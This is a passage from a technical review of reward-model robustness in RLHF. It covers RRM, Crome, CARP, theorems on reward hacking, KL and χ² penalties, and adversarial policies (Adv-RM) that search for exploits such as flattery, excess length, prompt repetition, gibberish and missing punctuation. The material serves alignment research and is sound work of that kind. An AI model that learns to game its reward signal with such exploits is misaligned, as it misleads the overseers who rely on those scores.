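The experimenters tested RRM on an exploit it was not designed to target by planting one in the training data. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the chosen responses and trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the result. They then sampled 8 or 64 new responses to each prompt, added the same opening to some of them at random, and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response. The RRM selected responses with the planted opening less often than the ordinary model did. This is a good design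 because the experimenters knew the exploit, but nothing in the training method was specific to it.

The results for length are similar. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the ordinary model's picks averaged 2,992 characters and RRM's averaged 1,770. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's, the ordinary model's picks had a length-corrected win rate of 40.5 percent, and RRM's had 62.8 percent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which uses an adversarial policy to search for exploits, also describes RRM as effective.

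A reward model could satisfy all of RRM's labels and keep its old biases by adding a bonus for length or bullet points only when a response addresses the prompt. The original comparisons, which remain in the training data, still reinforce that bonus, and the borrowed responses never provide evidence against it. A policy could then earn the bonus with long or bulleted responses, as long as they stayed on topic. The shorter picks suggest that trained networks do not fully learn this rule, but the data does not rule it out.

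The method also offers little protection against exploits that depend on the prompt. A response that agrees with the user's mistaken opinion, or repeats the user's own words before answering, loses that feature when RRM moves it to another prompt, so training on the moved copy teaches the reward model nothing about these exploits.

Two other groups have retrained RRM as a baseline. Srivastava and colleagues used about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used 70,000 of the original 700,000. All the reward models below started from the same 9-billion-parameter language model. Some are *pairwise*, meaning they compare two responses and pick the better one, and the others score each response separately. The table shows RRM's change in RewardBench accuracy,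 in percentage points, relative to an ordinary reward model from the same experiment.

| Experiment | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, separate scores | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues, separate scores | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

Only the gain on Chat Hard appears every time, and it is not a clean held-out result. RRM trains the model to reject answers to other questions, and *HARVE* took its off-topic pairs from Chat Hard.

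The loss on Safety in two of the four rows may occur because RRM teaches the reward model to mark down refusals in general. When a prompt asks for something harmful and the rejected response provides it, RRM pairs that response with refusals borrowed from other prompts and labels the harmful response as better because it is on topic. Polite refusals read much the same whatever the question, so the penalty may carry over to refusals written for the prompt itself.

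Lu and colleagues report a similar problem with their method, CARP. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response alone, and use the size of its error to adjust the reward model's training. Refusals of harmful requests look off topic by this measure, so they switch the adjustment off in extreme cases. Accuracy on Safety still fell from 89.7 to 88.2 percent.

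CARP reduced a bias toward length even though length does not appear in its loss. Given two versions of a response with the same content, the ordinary reward model scored the shorter one higher only 24.6 percent of the time. With CARP the figure was 48.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected without a length bias. But the researchers had chosen the decoder version by its performance on lengthened and flattering rewrites of the same 300 responses. Length therefore influenced the design, so the test was not fully held out.

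*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* leaves the training pairs unchanged and instead penalizes the reward model when its scores in a training batch do not sum to zero, which restrains abnormally large scores. The paper reports better robustness on unseen inputs in all four of its test scenarios. The penalty should help against any exploit that works by producing an extreme score, but it does not help the model distinguish a mildly flattering answer from a mildly better one.

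### Listing qualities instead of exploits

Srivastava and colleagues also avoid naming exploits, but their method, Crome, makes more targeted changes than RRM does. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a given question, then either improves one of those qualities in a rejected answer or worsens one in a chosen answer.

Crome trains on these edited pairs together with the tie-labeled pairs, in which two answers appear under an unrelated question. If Δ is the first response's score minus the second's, the full loss is

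$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)+\log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The first sum is the usual preference loss, over both original and edited pairs. The tie term is smallest when the two scores are equal, where it costs about 0.69 per pair. A two-point gap in either direction raises the cost to 1.13. The experiments set λ to 1. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would push tied scores apart, but its explanation makes the intention clear.)

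As with RRM, the researchers kept only new pairs that were difficult for an ordinary reward model, which left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. They then rebuilt *reWordBench*, whose data was not public, with 23 transformations. Crome's pairwise version was more accurate than the baselines on 21 of them. The size of its average advantage over RRM is less certain because the main text gives up to 9.1 points, an appendix gives 7.0, and the averages in that appendix, 72.7 and 64.7 percent, imply 8.0.

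Much of that 8-point advantage comes from higher accuracy overall, since Crome was 5.3 points more accurate than RRM on the original RewardBench items. The transformations lowered Crome's accuracy by about 15 points and RRM's by about 18, so roughly a third of the advantage reflects greater robustness. Unlike the gap penalty in *reWordBench*, Crome's training improved robustness without lowering accuracy on RewardBench. On new comparisons from its own training source, Crome was only half a point less accurate than an ordinary reward model.

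Crome's advantage over RRM depends heavily on which language model edits the answers. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor, Crome beat RRM by the 8 points above. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, the advantage fell by more than half, to 3.2 points, and Crome improved on 18 of the 23 transformations. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the method's strength goes beyond the editor's knowledge, which is true only of the remaining 3.2 points.

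The ties also mattered, since a version of Crome trained only on the edited pairs did worse than every version with ties. On the transformed items, the best version used a different kind of tie, in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. RRM's ties had made little difference, perhaps because its other pairs already included attractive responses as the rejected answers.

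Like RRM's borrowed responses, ties on unrelated questions allow a reward model to remain biased when judging relevant answers. According to the paper's appendix, the reward model learns to reward bullet points only when the answer is relevant. This is better than rewarding them everywhere, but a policy that answers the question can still earn extra reward by adding bullet points.

Crome still needs a list, but of qualities rather than exploits. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table showing two causes of global warming, and the language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is a sensible choice because the user asked for a table, but formatting and length are also among the most common exploits. If the language model wrongly counts a superficial feature as a quality, Crome will train the reward model to favor it.

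### The theorem behind Crome

Srivastava and colleagues support their method with a theorem about an idealized case. Each answer has *k* causal attributes, which determine its quality, and *ℓ* spurious ones, which do not. Every attribute is either present or absent. The true reward depends only on the causal attributes, individually or in pairs. The learned reward may use all the attributes and any product of two of them.

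Each of the *m* training pairs consists of an answer and a copy in which exactly one causal attribute has been reversed. Many reward functions fit such pairs perfectly, and the learner picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute size. With high probability, the error in its coefficients is then at most

$$C\,\lVert\theta_{\text{rest}}\rVert_1\left(\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

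where *C* is a constant and $\lVert\theta_{\text{rest}}\rVert_1$ is the total absolute size of the true coefficients, leaving out a small number of the largest.

The argument is that if an edit changes an answer's accuracy but not its length, length cancels out when the learner compares the two versions. Length then cannot help explain why one version is better, so the learner gives it no weight. Products such as "accurate and long" do not cancel, and the learner has to rule them out from the data, but their number affects the bound only through a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 to 10,000 spurious ones raises the square-root term by only about 40 percent. If real training worked this way, nobody would need to list the spurious attributes.

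The cancellation requires ideal edits and that no spurious attribute depend on a causal one. Real answers often violate the second condition. A more complete answer is usually longer, so even a perfect edit for completeness would usually change length too. If every improved copy is longer, length no longer cancels, because the longer answer is the preferred one in every pair. These pairs can then teach the reward model to reward length.

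The paper's diagrams show spurious attributes changing together with causal ones, which is partly why it uses ties on unrelated questions. But the theorem covers only the edited pairs, so it offers no guarantee for the ties, which are needed for the cases where the theorem's assumptions fail.

The theorem's bound is also too loose to add anything for the five causal attributes Crome used. The proof sets *C* to $4\sqrt{2}$, about 5.7, and leaves out fewer than *k*/80 of the largest coefficients. With five attributes, it leaves out none, so the bound is at least 4.5 times the total size of the true coefficients. The learner's rule already limits the error to twice that size, because the coefficients it picks cannot be larger in total than the true ones. The theorem is useful for explaining why careful edits might protect against unnamed exploits, but the evidence that they do is experimental.

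### Static tests and optimization

Training can reduce errors on exploits that were not listed, at least in static tests, where designers fix the test items without searching for the trained model's weak points. Training on professional patterns in *HARVE* slightly reduced errors on general ones, and Crome became more accurate under transformations it had not been trained on. The slogan that training "removes only what is listed" is therefore too strong for these tests. However, the held-out families may have been fairly close to the training data, and Srivastava and colleagues leave open whether Crome would be robust to drastically different spurious features.

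Held-out families are also designed by hand, so they include only perturbations that someone has already thought of. *reWordBench*, for example, adapted most of its transformations from earlier research. If people tend to think of similar perturbations, the training and held-out families will share features that more unusual exploits lack, and the test will overstate the protection. A planted exploit like the one in RRM's experiment avoids some of this bias because the experimenters can make it as arbitrary as they like, but they still have to choose it.

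A more serious limitation is that nobody optimizes the test items against the reward model. *reWordBench* designs its transformations without reference to any particular model and expects learned attacks to do more damage. Kang and colleagues found that heavy artificial snow placed at random hardly affected their image classifiers, but lighter snow optimized against a classifier caused confident mistakes.

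Even mild selection can expose weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. Srivastava and colleagues sampled several responses to each harmful prompt in WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, and used a reward model to choose one. With two responses, attacks succeeded 32.8 percent of the time under an ordinary reward model and 32.2 percent under Crome. With 32 responses, the rates rose to 42.1 and 39.4 percent. The increase was about a quarter smaller under Crome, but the output still became less safe. Choosing the best of 32 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats.

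## Why a finite list leaves room for a policy that searches

A test measures how often a reward model is wrong on average, while reinforcement learning favors the responses that the reward model overrates most. A mistake too rare to appear in any test can therefore become a trained policy's usual behavior. This is the main theoretical objection to relying on a list of perturbations, and it is correct, but how much it matters depends on how large and how rare the remaining exploits are, and on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

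### Averages and maxima

Suppose a team samples a million responses from the starting policy and finds that its hardened reward model overrates none of them. An exploit that occurs once in ten million responses has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in that sample. If it adds 20 points to the score and β is 1, it makes up 98 percent of the optimal policy's output.

A larger sample would catch this exploit but could still miss a rarer one with a larger bonus. Any finite set of training pairs and test items omits some bad response, and some reward function scores every item in the set correctly but gives that response the highest score of all. A policy that fully maximized this function would produce only that response. Good results on a finite list therefore guarantee nothing about the trained policy without an assumption about how the reward model scores responses outside the list. Crome's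 theorem, for example, assumes a restricted form of reward function.

If a reward model is within ε points of the true reward on every response, replacing one with the other is guaranteed to change any policy's expected reward by at most ε, and the KL divergence between the two optimal policies is at most 2ε/β nats. *PoEM* (2026), which predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policies, contrasts this guarantee with a good average fit on a sample of responses. A rare response with a large error can dominate the term that sets the KL divergence without changing the average. But no team can test for the largest error directly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens.

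Average error still provides a weaker guarantee, which Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, state as a bound. The gap between a policy's average score and its true average reward is at most

$$C\sqrt{L}$$

where *L* is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of responses it was trained on, and *C* measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. If the policy produces only one kind of response, which made up a fraction *q* of the training distribution, *C* is at least $1/\sqrt{q}$. Errors on a rare kind of response add little to *L*, but a policy that specializes in that kind has a large *C*.

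### What Skalse and colleagues proved

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize an imperfect reward, or *proxy*. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, increasing its expected score during training never lowers the expected true reward.

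"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, this proxy is hackable too, because it scores cleaning the attic half the time higher than cleaning the kitchen every time, and the owner prefers the reverse.

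Their first theorem generalizes the failure to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly some policy together with every small variation on it. If neither reward is constant on such a set, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies.

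Under the theorem, a reward model can be hackable even if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1.1 and 2. One policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the best response 52 percent of the time and the worst 48 percent. The second policy has the higher average true reward, 1.04 against 1, but the reward model gives the first a higher average score, 1.1 against 1.04. This reversal makes the reward model hackable, although a policy that fully maximized the model's score would always give the best response.

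By this standard, nearly every learned reward model is hackable, with or without a list of perturbations, so the theorem can't be used to tell a good list from a bad one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a language model's own policies, because a network with billions of parameters can't reach every small variation on its behavior across all possible texts. The paper shows that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets of policies that contain no open set and fails for others.

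Their second theorem is more encouraging. It states that for any finite set of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints from a training run, there is a useful unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs a further condition that rules out sets whose policies all lie on a single line, such as different mixtures of the same two policies. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward has no way to recognize it.

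Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion using economics. They assume that a response has many qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the AI system divides limited effort among them. They prove that an optimized system never puts more effort into the uncovered qualities than is ideal, and usually puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug.

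The proof does not establish how much quality is lost, and the loss can be small. Suppose ten qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and an evaluation that covers nine of them drives half of the system's behavior. The share of effort spent on the tenth quality falls from 10 percent to under 3 percent, but total quality falls by only about 1.2 percent. The loss would be larger if the omitted quality were more important, as factual accuracy often is.

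### A thousand exploits

A worked example shows how much a list can achieve. Suppose that 1,000 exploits remain in a reward model. No response shows more than one of them, each occurs in one of every 100,000 responses from the starting policy, and each adds the same bonus *B* to the score. Together they make up a fraction *q* = 0.01 of the starting policy's responses. The cheapest way to produce only exploits is to keep their relative frequencies and drop everything else, which costs

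$$\ln\frac{1}{q} = \ln 100 \approx 4.6 \text{ nats}$$

of KL divergence. Now suppose the designers patch 900 of the exploits perfectly, so that those earn no bonus. On responses from the starting policy, the measured failure rate falls by 90 percent, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The cost of producing only exploits rises to ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, an increase of only half. Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds another 2.3 nats. Even with a single exploit left, the cost is 11.5 nats.

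The bound by Tang and colleagues does not improve after the patch for a policy that produces only exploits. The root mean squared error falls from 0.1*B* to about 0.032*B*, but *C* rises from 10 to about 32. Their product remains *B*, which is also the actual gap between the policy's score and its true reward.

Selecting the best of several samples has a similar effect without any training. If an exploit always outscores ordinary responses, the top-scoring response out of 16 is an exploit 15 percent of the time before the patch and 1.6 percent afterward. With 1,000 responses, it is an exploit almost every time before the patch and still 63 percent of the time afterward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the highest-scoring outcome has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The KL divergence levels off as the number of samples grows, then rises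 again at around 100,000 samples, when selection starts to find that outcome.

### When the list is enough

These calculations show what exploitation costs, but a policy trained with a KL penalty exploits only if the bonus is worth the cost. If all responses score alike apart from the bonus, the optimal policy's share of exploits, *p*, satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{B/\beta}$$

Exploits make up half of the responses when $B/\beta = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. That threshold is about 4.6 before the patch and 6.9 afterward. When $\beta = 1$, exploits worth 5 points make up 60 percent of the responses before the patch and 13 percent afterward. The table gives the share for other values.

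| *B*/β | Exploits before the patch | Exploits after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 5% |
| 6 | 80% | 29% |
| 8 | 97% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 96% |

The patch divides the odds of an exploit by about ten in every row. This removes about nine-tenths of exploits when they are uncommon, but users would hardly notice a change when exploits dominate the output.

Raising β can achieve more than adding patches. Doubling β doubles the bonus that exploits need to make up half of the output, from 4.6 to 9.2 points. Patching would have to remove 990 of the 1,000 exploits to have the same effect. But a larger β also holds back real improvements, while a patch ideally affects only the exploit.

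Protection that carries over to unlisted exploits also helps more than the average suggests. Suppose *B*/β is 8 and the 900 patches also lower it by a quarter, to 6, for the other 100 exploits. The share of exploits is then 29 percent instead of 75 percent. The partial carry-over seen in held-out tests could make a large difference if it lowers the bonus of unlisted exploits rather than only correcting cases that were already close.

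Some training runs limit the total KL divergence instead of penalizing it. In the worst case, a policy uses all of the permitted divergence to produce exploits. A limit of 1.6 nats allows exploits to make up half of the responses before the patch and about a third afterward. With a limit of 0.05 nats, the shares are about 5.5 and 2.3 percent. A tight limit keeps exploits uncommon even without the patch, but it leaves little room for improvement of any kind.

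### Which exploits the list misses

Which 900 exploits the designers patch matters a great deal in practice, but not in the example so far, because every exploit there has the same bonus. Suppose instead that 900 of the exploits are weak, with a bonus of 4β, and 100 are strong, with a bonus of 10β, and that all of them are still equally frequent in the starting policy.

| Exploits patched | Fall in measured failure rate | Exploits in the optimal policy's output |
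|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96% |
| All 900 weak ones | 90% | 96% |
| All 100 strong ones and 800 weak ones | 90% | 5% |
| Only the 100 strong ones | 10% | 33% |

The lists in the second and third rows produce the same measured improvement, but the second list achieves almost nothing and the third nearly solves the problem. The list in the last row is a ninth as long as the second and barely changes the failure rate, yet it does much better. A failure rate weighted only by frequency is therefore a poor guide to which exploits to patch next.

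The source of a team's list affects which of these rows the team is likely to be in. Strong exploits make up only 10 percent of the exploits in responses sampled from the starting policy, so a designer who reads those responses will mostly find weak ones. Strong exploits make up 98 percent of the exploits in the optimal policy's output, which is another reason to take candidates from failed training runs. Exploits that designers imagine could be strong or weak, since the reward model doesn't necessarily give high scores to exploits that are easy to imagine.

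The worst case is a reward model whose rarest exploits are also its most rewarding. An exploit with a frequency of one in a billion needs a bonus of about 21β to make up half of the output, only four and a half times the original threshold of 4.6β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the score is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the frequency of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. If errors in the reward cause the heavy tail and true quality has no such tail, those policies may be no better than the starting one.

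If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality arbitrarily high, provided that true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues note that real errors do not seem to be independent of quality. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the tails of the score under the starting policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the gain in score is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Applied to the errors alone, this bound limits how much a policy can gain from them when it stays close to the starting policy.

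### Making rare responses more expensive

Patching helps so little in these examples because the KL divergence penalty grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer under the starting policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization and proposes using the χ² divergence, which penalizes the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting policy's, rather than the logarithm of that ratio.

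In the original example, a policy that produces only exploits has a χ² divergence of 99 from the starting policy before the patch and 999 afterward. If the penalty is β times the χ² divergence, the threshold value of *B*/β at which exploits make up half of the output is about 99 before the patch and 999 afterward. Values of β aren't comparable between χ² and KL penalties, but relative changes in the threshold are. The same 900 patches multiply it by ten under a χ² penalty and by only 1.5 under a KL penalty.

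In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove that a penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. If *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's behavior, the true reward must rise whenever the proxy's gain, measured in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 4, for example, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations for the guarantee to apply. The correlation, like a test score, is an average that can hide large errors, but the χ² term grows fast enough to cover the worst of them.

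In their language model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for χ². Using a penalty mattered far more than which of the two it was, at least when the researchers could tune its strength against the true reward.

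Stopping early also limits what a policy can do with rare exploits. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared training on a proxy with training on the true reward when the two differ only on a set of responses that is rare under the starting policy. They proved that the two policies stay close for a certain length of training. In their bound, making the set ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to that length, so further patching extends the guaranteed period only logarithmically. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* observed longer training before collapse, which is consistent with this result. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple linear policy, and it does not show that the policies diverge once the guaranteed period ends.

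### What only measurement can settle

The proofs show that a finite list can't guarantee safety on its own. Which row of the tables applies depends on how many exploits remain in a particular reward model and how much each one adds to the score, and the proofs don't establish either number.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a language model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the average for ordinary responses, and the language model's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the starting policy and gain about 0.02 points on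 average. This is reassuring about strange token sequences, but less so about fluent exploits such as flattery, which are far more probable under the starting policy. Both reward models are also old, and light tails in one reward model don't imply light tails in another.

Shang and colleagues tested how well a reward model's average ranking accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model. They then changed the accuracy measure to ignore a ranking mistake if the worse response scored below the policy's average, since training does not generally favor such responses. The new measure usually predicted the gain better, as one would expect if the policy mainly follows high scores, but its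 correlation with the gain was still below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

Giving less weight to comparisons whose responses were improbable under the starting policy did not consistently help. Mistakes on rare responses in the test data were therefore probably not the main reason that accuracy predicted so poorly. We can learn little from this result about exploits that are missing from the test data, because reweighting the data cannot reveal them.

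## Searching for missed exploits with an adversarial policy

One way to search for exploits that are missing from the test data is to train an *adversarial policy*, a language model rewarded for writing responses that the reward model overrates.

Overrated responses are hard to tell from good ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tested a policy trained only to get a high score, using ordinary reinforcement learning for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Only about 8 percent of the attacks produced a pair of responses that the reward model and the gold reward ranked in opposite orders. Many of the responses were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A search therefore needs some further evidence that a high score is undeserved, and people can't provide it for thousands of responses.

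### How Adv-RM works

Adv-RM, the method proposed in that paper, gets this sign from a second reward model. It needs the scores of both models and a set of prompts, but no list of exploits. After putting the scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the researchers train the adversarial policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

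$r_1$ is the score from the target model and $r_2$ is the score from the second model. The threshold *T*(*x*) is the target model's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, and *C* is a constant large enough to make every response below the threshold a bad choice. The table shows invented cases with λ = 10 and *T*(*x*) = 0.

| Response | Target score | Second score | Adversarial reward |
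|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that only the target model rewards | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| Good answer that the second model underrates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Good answer that both models like | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Exploit that both models reward | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Bad answer that neither model likes | −2 | −3 | −2 − *C* |

Without the threshold, the bad answer would earn 28, more than any other response in the table, and the policy would learn to write bad answers that aren't exploits. With equal weights, the exploit in the first row and the good answer in the second would both earn 3. In the paper's tests, removing the threshold cut the success rate from 92.9 percent to zero, and equal weights cut it to 16.4 percent.

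The researchers then keep only responses whose target score is above the threshold and whose weighted score difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy. If those differences follow a normal distribution, about one in 40 of the starting policy's responses would pass the second test. Without this filter, the success rate falls to 73.3 percent.

Each surviving response becomes the rejected half of a training pair. The chosen half is a response from the starting policy that the target model scored above average. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. Nobody reads the pairs, so the labels depend on the second model being right when it gives a very low score.

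### What the search found

The main experiment used a large reward model as the gold reward. The target model and the second model each had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same comparisons in different orders. An attack counted as a strict success if the target model scored the response above the starting policy's average while its gold reward was in roughly the worst 2.5 percent. Adv-RM achieved this on 92.9 percent of its training prompts and all test prompts.

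Replacing words with synonyms never met the strict standard, and neither did rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or satire. The strict standard exaggerates Adv-RM's advantage, because swapping synonyms in a decent answer rarely makes it terrible. A looser standard requires only that the target model and the gold reward rank a pair in opposite orders. By that standard, synonym replacement succeeded on 10 percent of training prompts and 19 percent of test prompts, while Adv-RM succeeded on at least 99 percent of both.

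The looser figure also checks the labels, since the gold reward scored nearly every adversarial response as the worse one. Disagreement between reward models is much less informative about the quality of ordinary responses. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 for the starting policy's responses and −0.70 for the adversarial ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Disagreement seems to help much more when a search pushes it to extremes than when it is used as a routine penalty on every response.

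The researchers also attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which each judge preferred the response that the target model scored lower.

| Target model | Weakness found | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83 | 71 | 24 |
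| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | Missing punctuation | 79 | 76 | 82 |

According to the human judges, synonym replacement succeeded 13 to 20 percent of the time and ordinary overoptimization 18 to 24 percent. None of the three weaknesses is among the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues listed, and a designer would have little reason to guess which model had which weakness. The Llama-Nemotron result also shows how much the choice of gold reward matters. Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people noticed, perhaps because it gave little weight to a stretch of gibberish inside otherwise normal text.

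Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. The Skywork attacks transferred weakly, and the paper found no transfer between the two Nemotron models. This is partly due to the method. Llama-Nemotron was the second model in the attacks on the other two, so the adversarial reward favored responses that Llama-Nemotron scored low, and these were unlikely to work as attacks on it. Even so, a list of exploits compiled for one reward model may not help much in predicting those of another.

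### Retraining and its cost

Retraining made later reinforcement learning more stable. In the experiments with real preference data, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. All the retrained reward models had 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show that retraining would remove the weaknesses of the three larger models.

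Training a reward model took about 32 hours of A100 GPU time and training a policy about 192, so an ordinary run took about 224 GPU-hours. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 192 for the adversarial policy and 32 for the new reward model. Two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours, three times that of an ordinary run. This total excludes training the second reward model and running the last attack, which failed.

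Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the pairs were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. This is plausible because Li and colleagues had a similar result with fifty strings, mostly from two classes of exploit. Designers could instead read a sample of the attacks, identify the pattern, and write a generator for it. For example, a rule that strips punctuation from any response would produce thousands of pairs on varied subjects, though nobody in these experiments tried this.

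### When the attack stops working

After two rounds, Adv-RM's attack no longer succeeded, and further rounds brought little gain. The retrained reward model had become robust to this attacker, which started from one language model and was trained with one reward formula. Other attackers might still have found exploits.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the Adv-RM experiments did not include standard attacks on the retrained models. In their own experiments, they trained reward models against particular attacks and then tested them against several. Each attack edited a rejected response until it outscored the chosen one or 512 steps had passed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

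| Reward model trained against | Simple character and word edits | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| A combination of methods | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

Training against gradient-guided swaps also gave some protection against simple edits, but it hardly reduced the success rate of swaps suggested by a language model. Those attacks did take longer, averaging 76 steps instead of 49. A tester who stopped after 60 steps would have concluded that the reward model was far more robust than it was. A report that an attack no longer succeeds is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how long the attacker searched.

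The combined training also inserted random sentences and slightly perturbed the model's numerical representation of the text. Policies trained on the resulting reward model stayed closer to their starting point. A language model judge preferred their answers to those of policies trained on the ordinary reward model, by 46 to 40 percent at the stronger of two KL penalties. Using several different kinds of attacker seems worthwhile, even though no combination stopped all of them.

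The space an attacker searches also matters. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model almost always scored above GPT-5's answers. Random text almost never outscored those answers.

### Exploits that both models reward

Adv-RM cannot find an exploit that both reward models score equally. In the table of invented cases, a good answer and an exploit get the same high scores from both models, so they earn the same adversarial reward. Afrin and Shihab prove this limit for any number of models. If we add some amount to a response's true quality and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the models agree because a response is good or because they share an error.

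Adding more models does not solve the problem. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance $V_s$ and a separate part with variance $V_o$, all independent of one another. For *J* models,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = V_s + \frac{V_o}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,V_o$$

The error that the reward models share does not affect their disagreement, and averaging the models does not reduce it. If the shared error and each model's independent error both have variance 1, going from two models to ten lowers the variance of the average error from 1.5 to 1.1, and adding more models can never bring it below 1.

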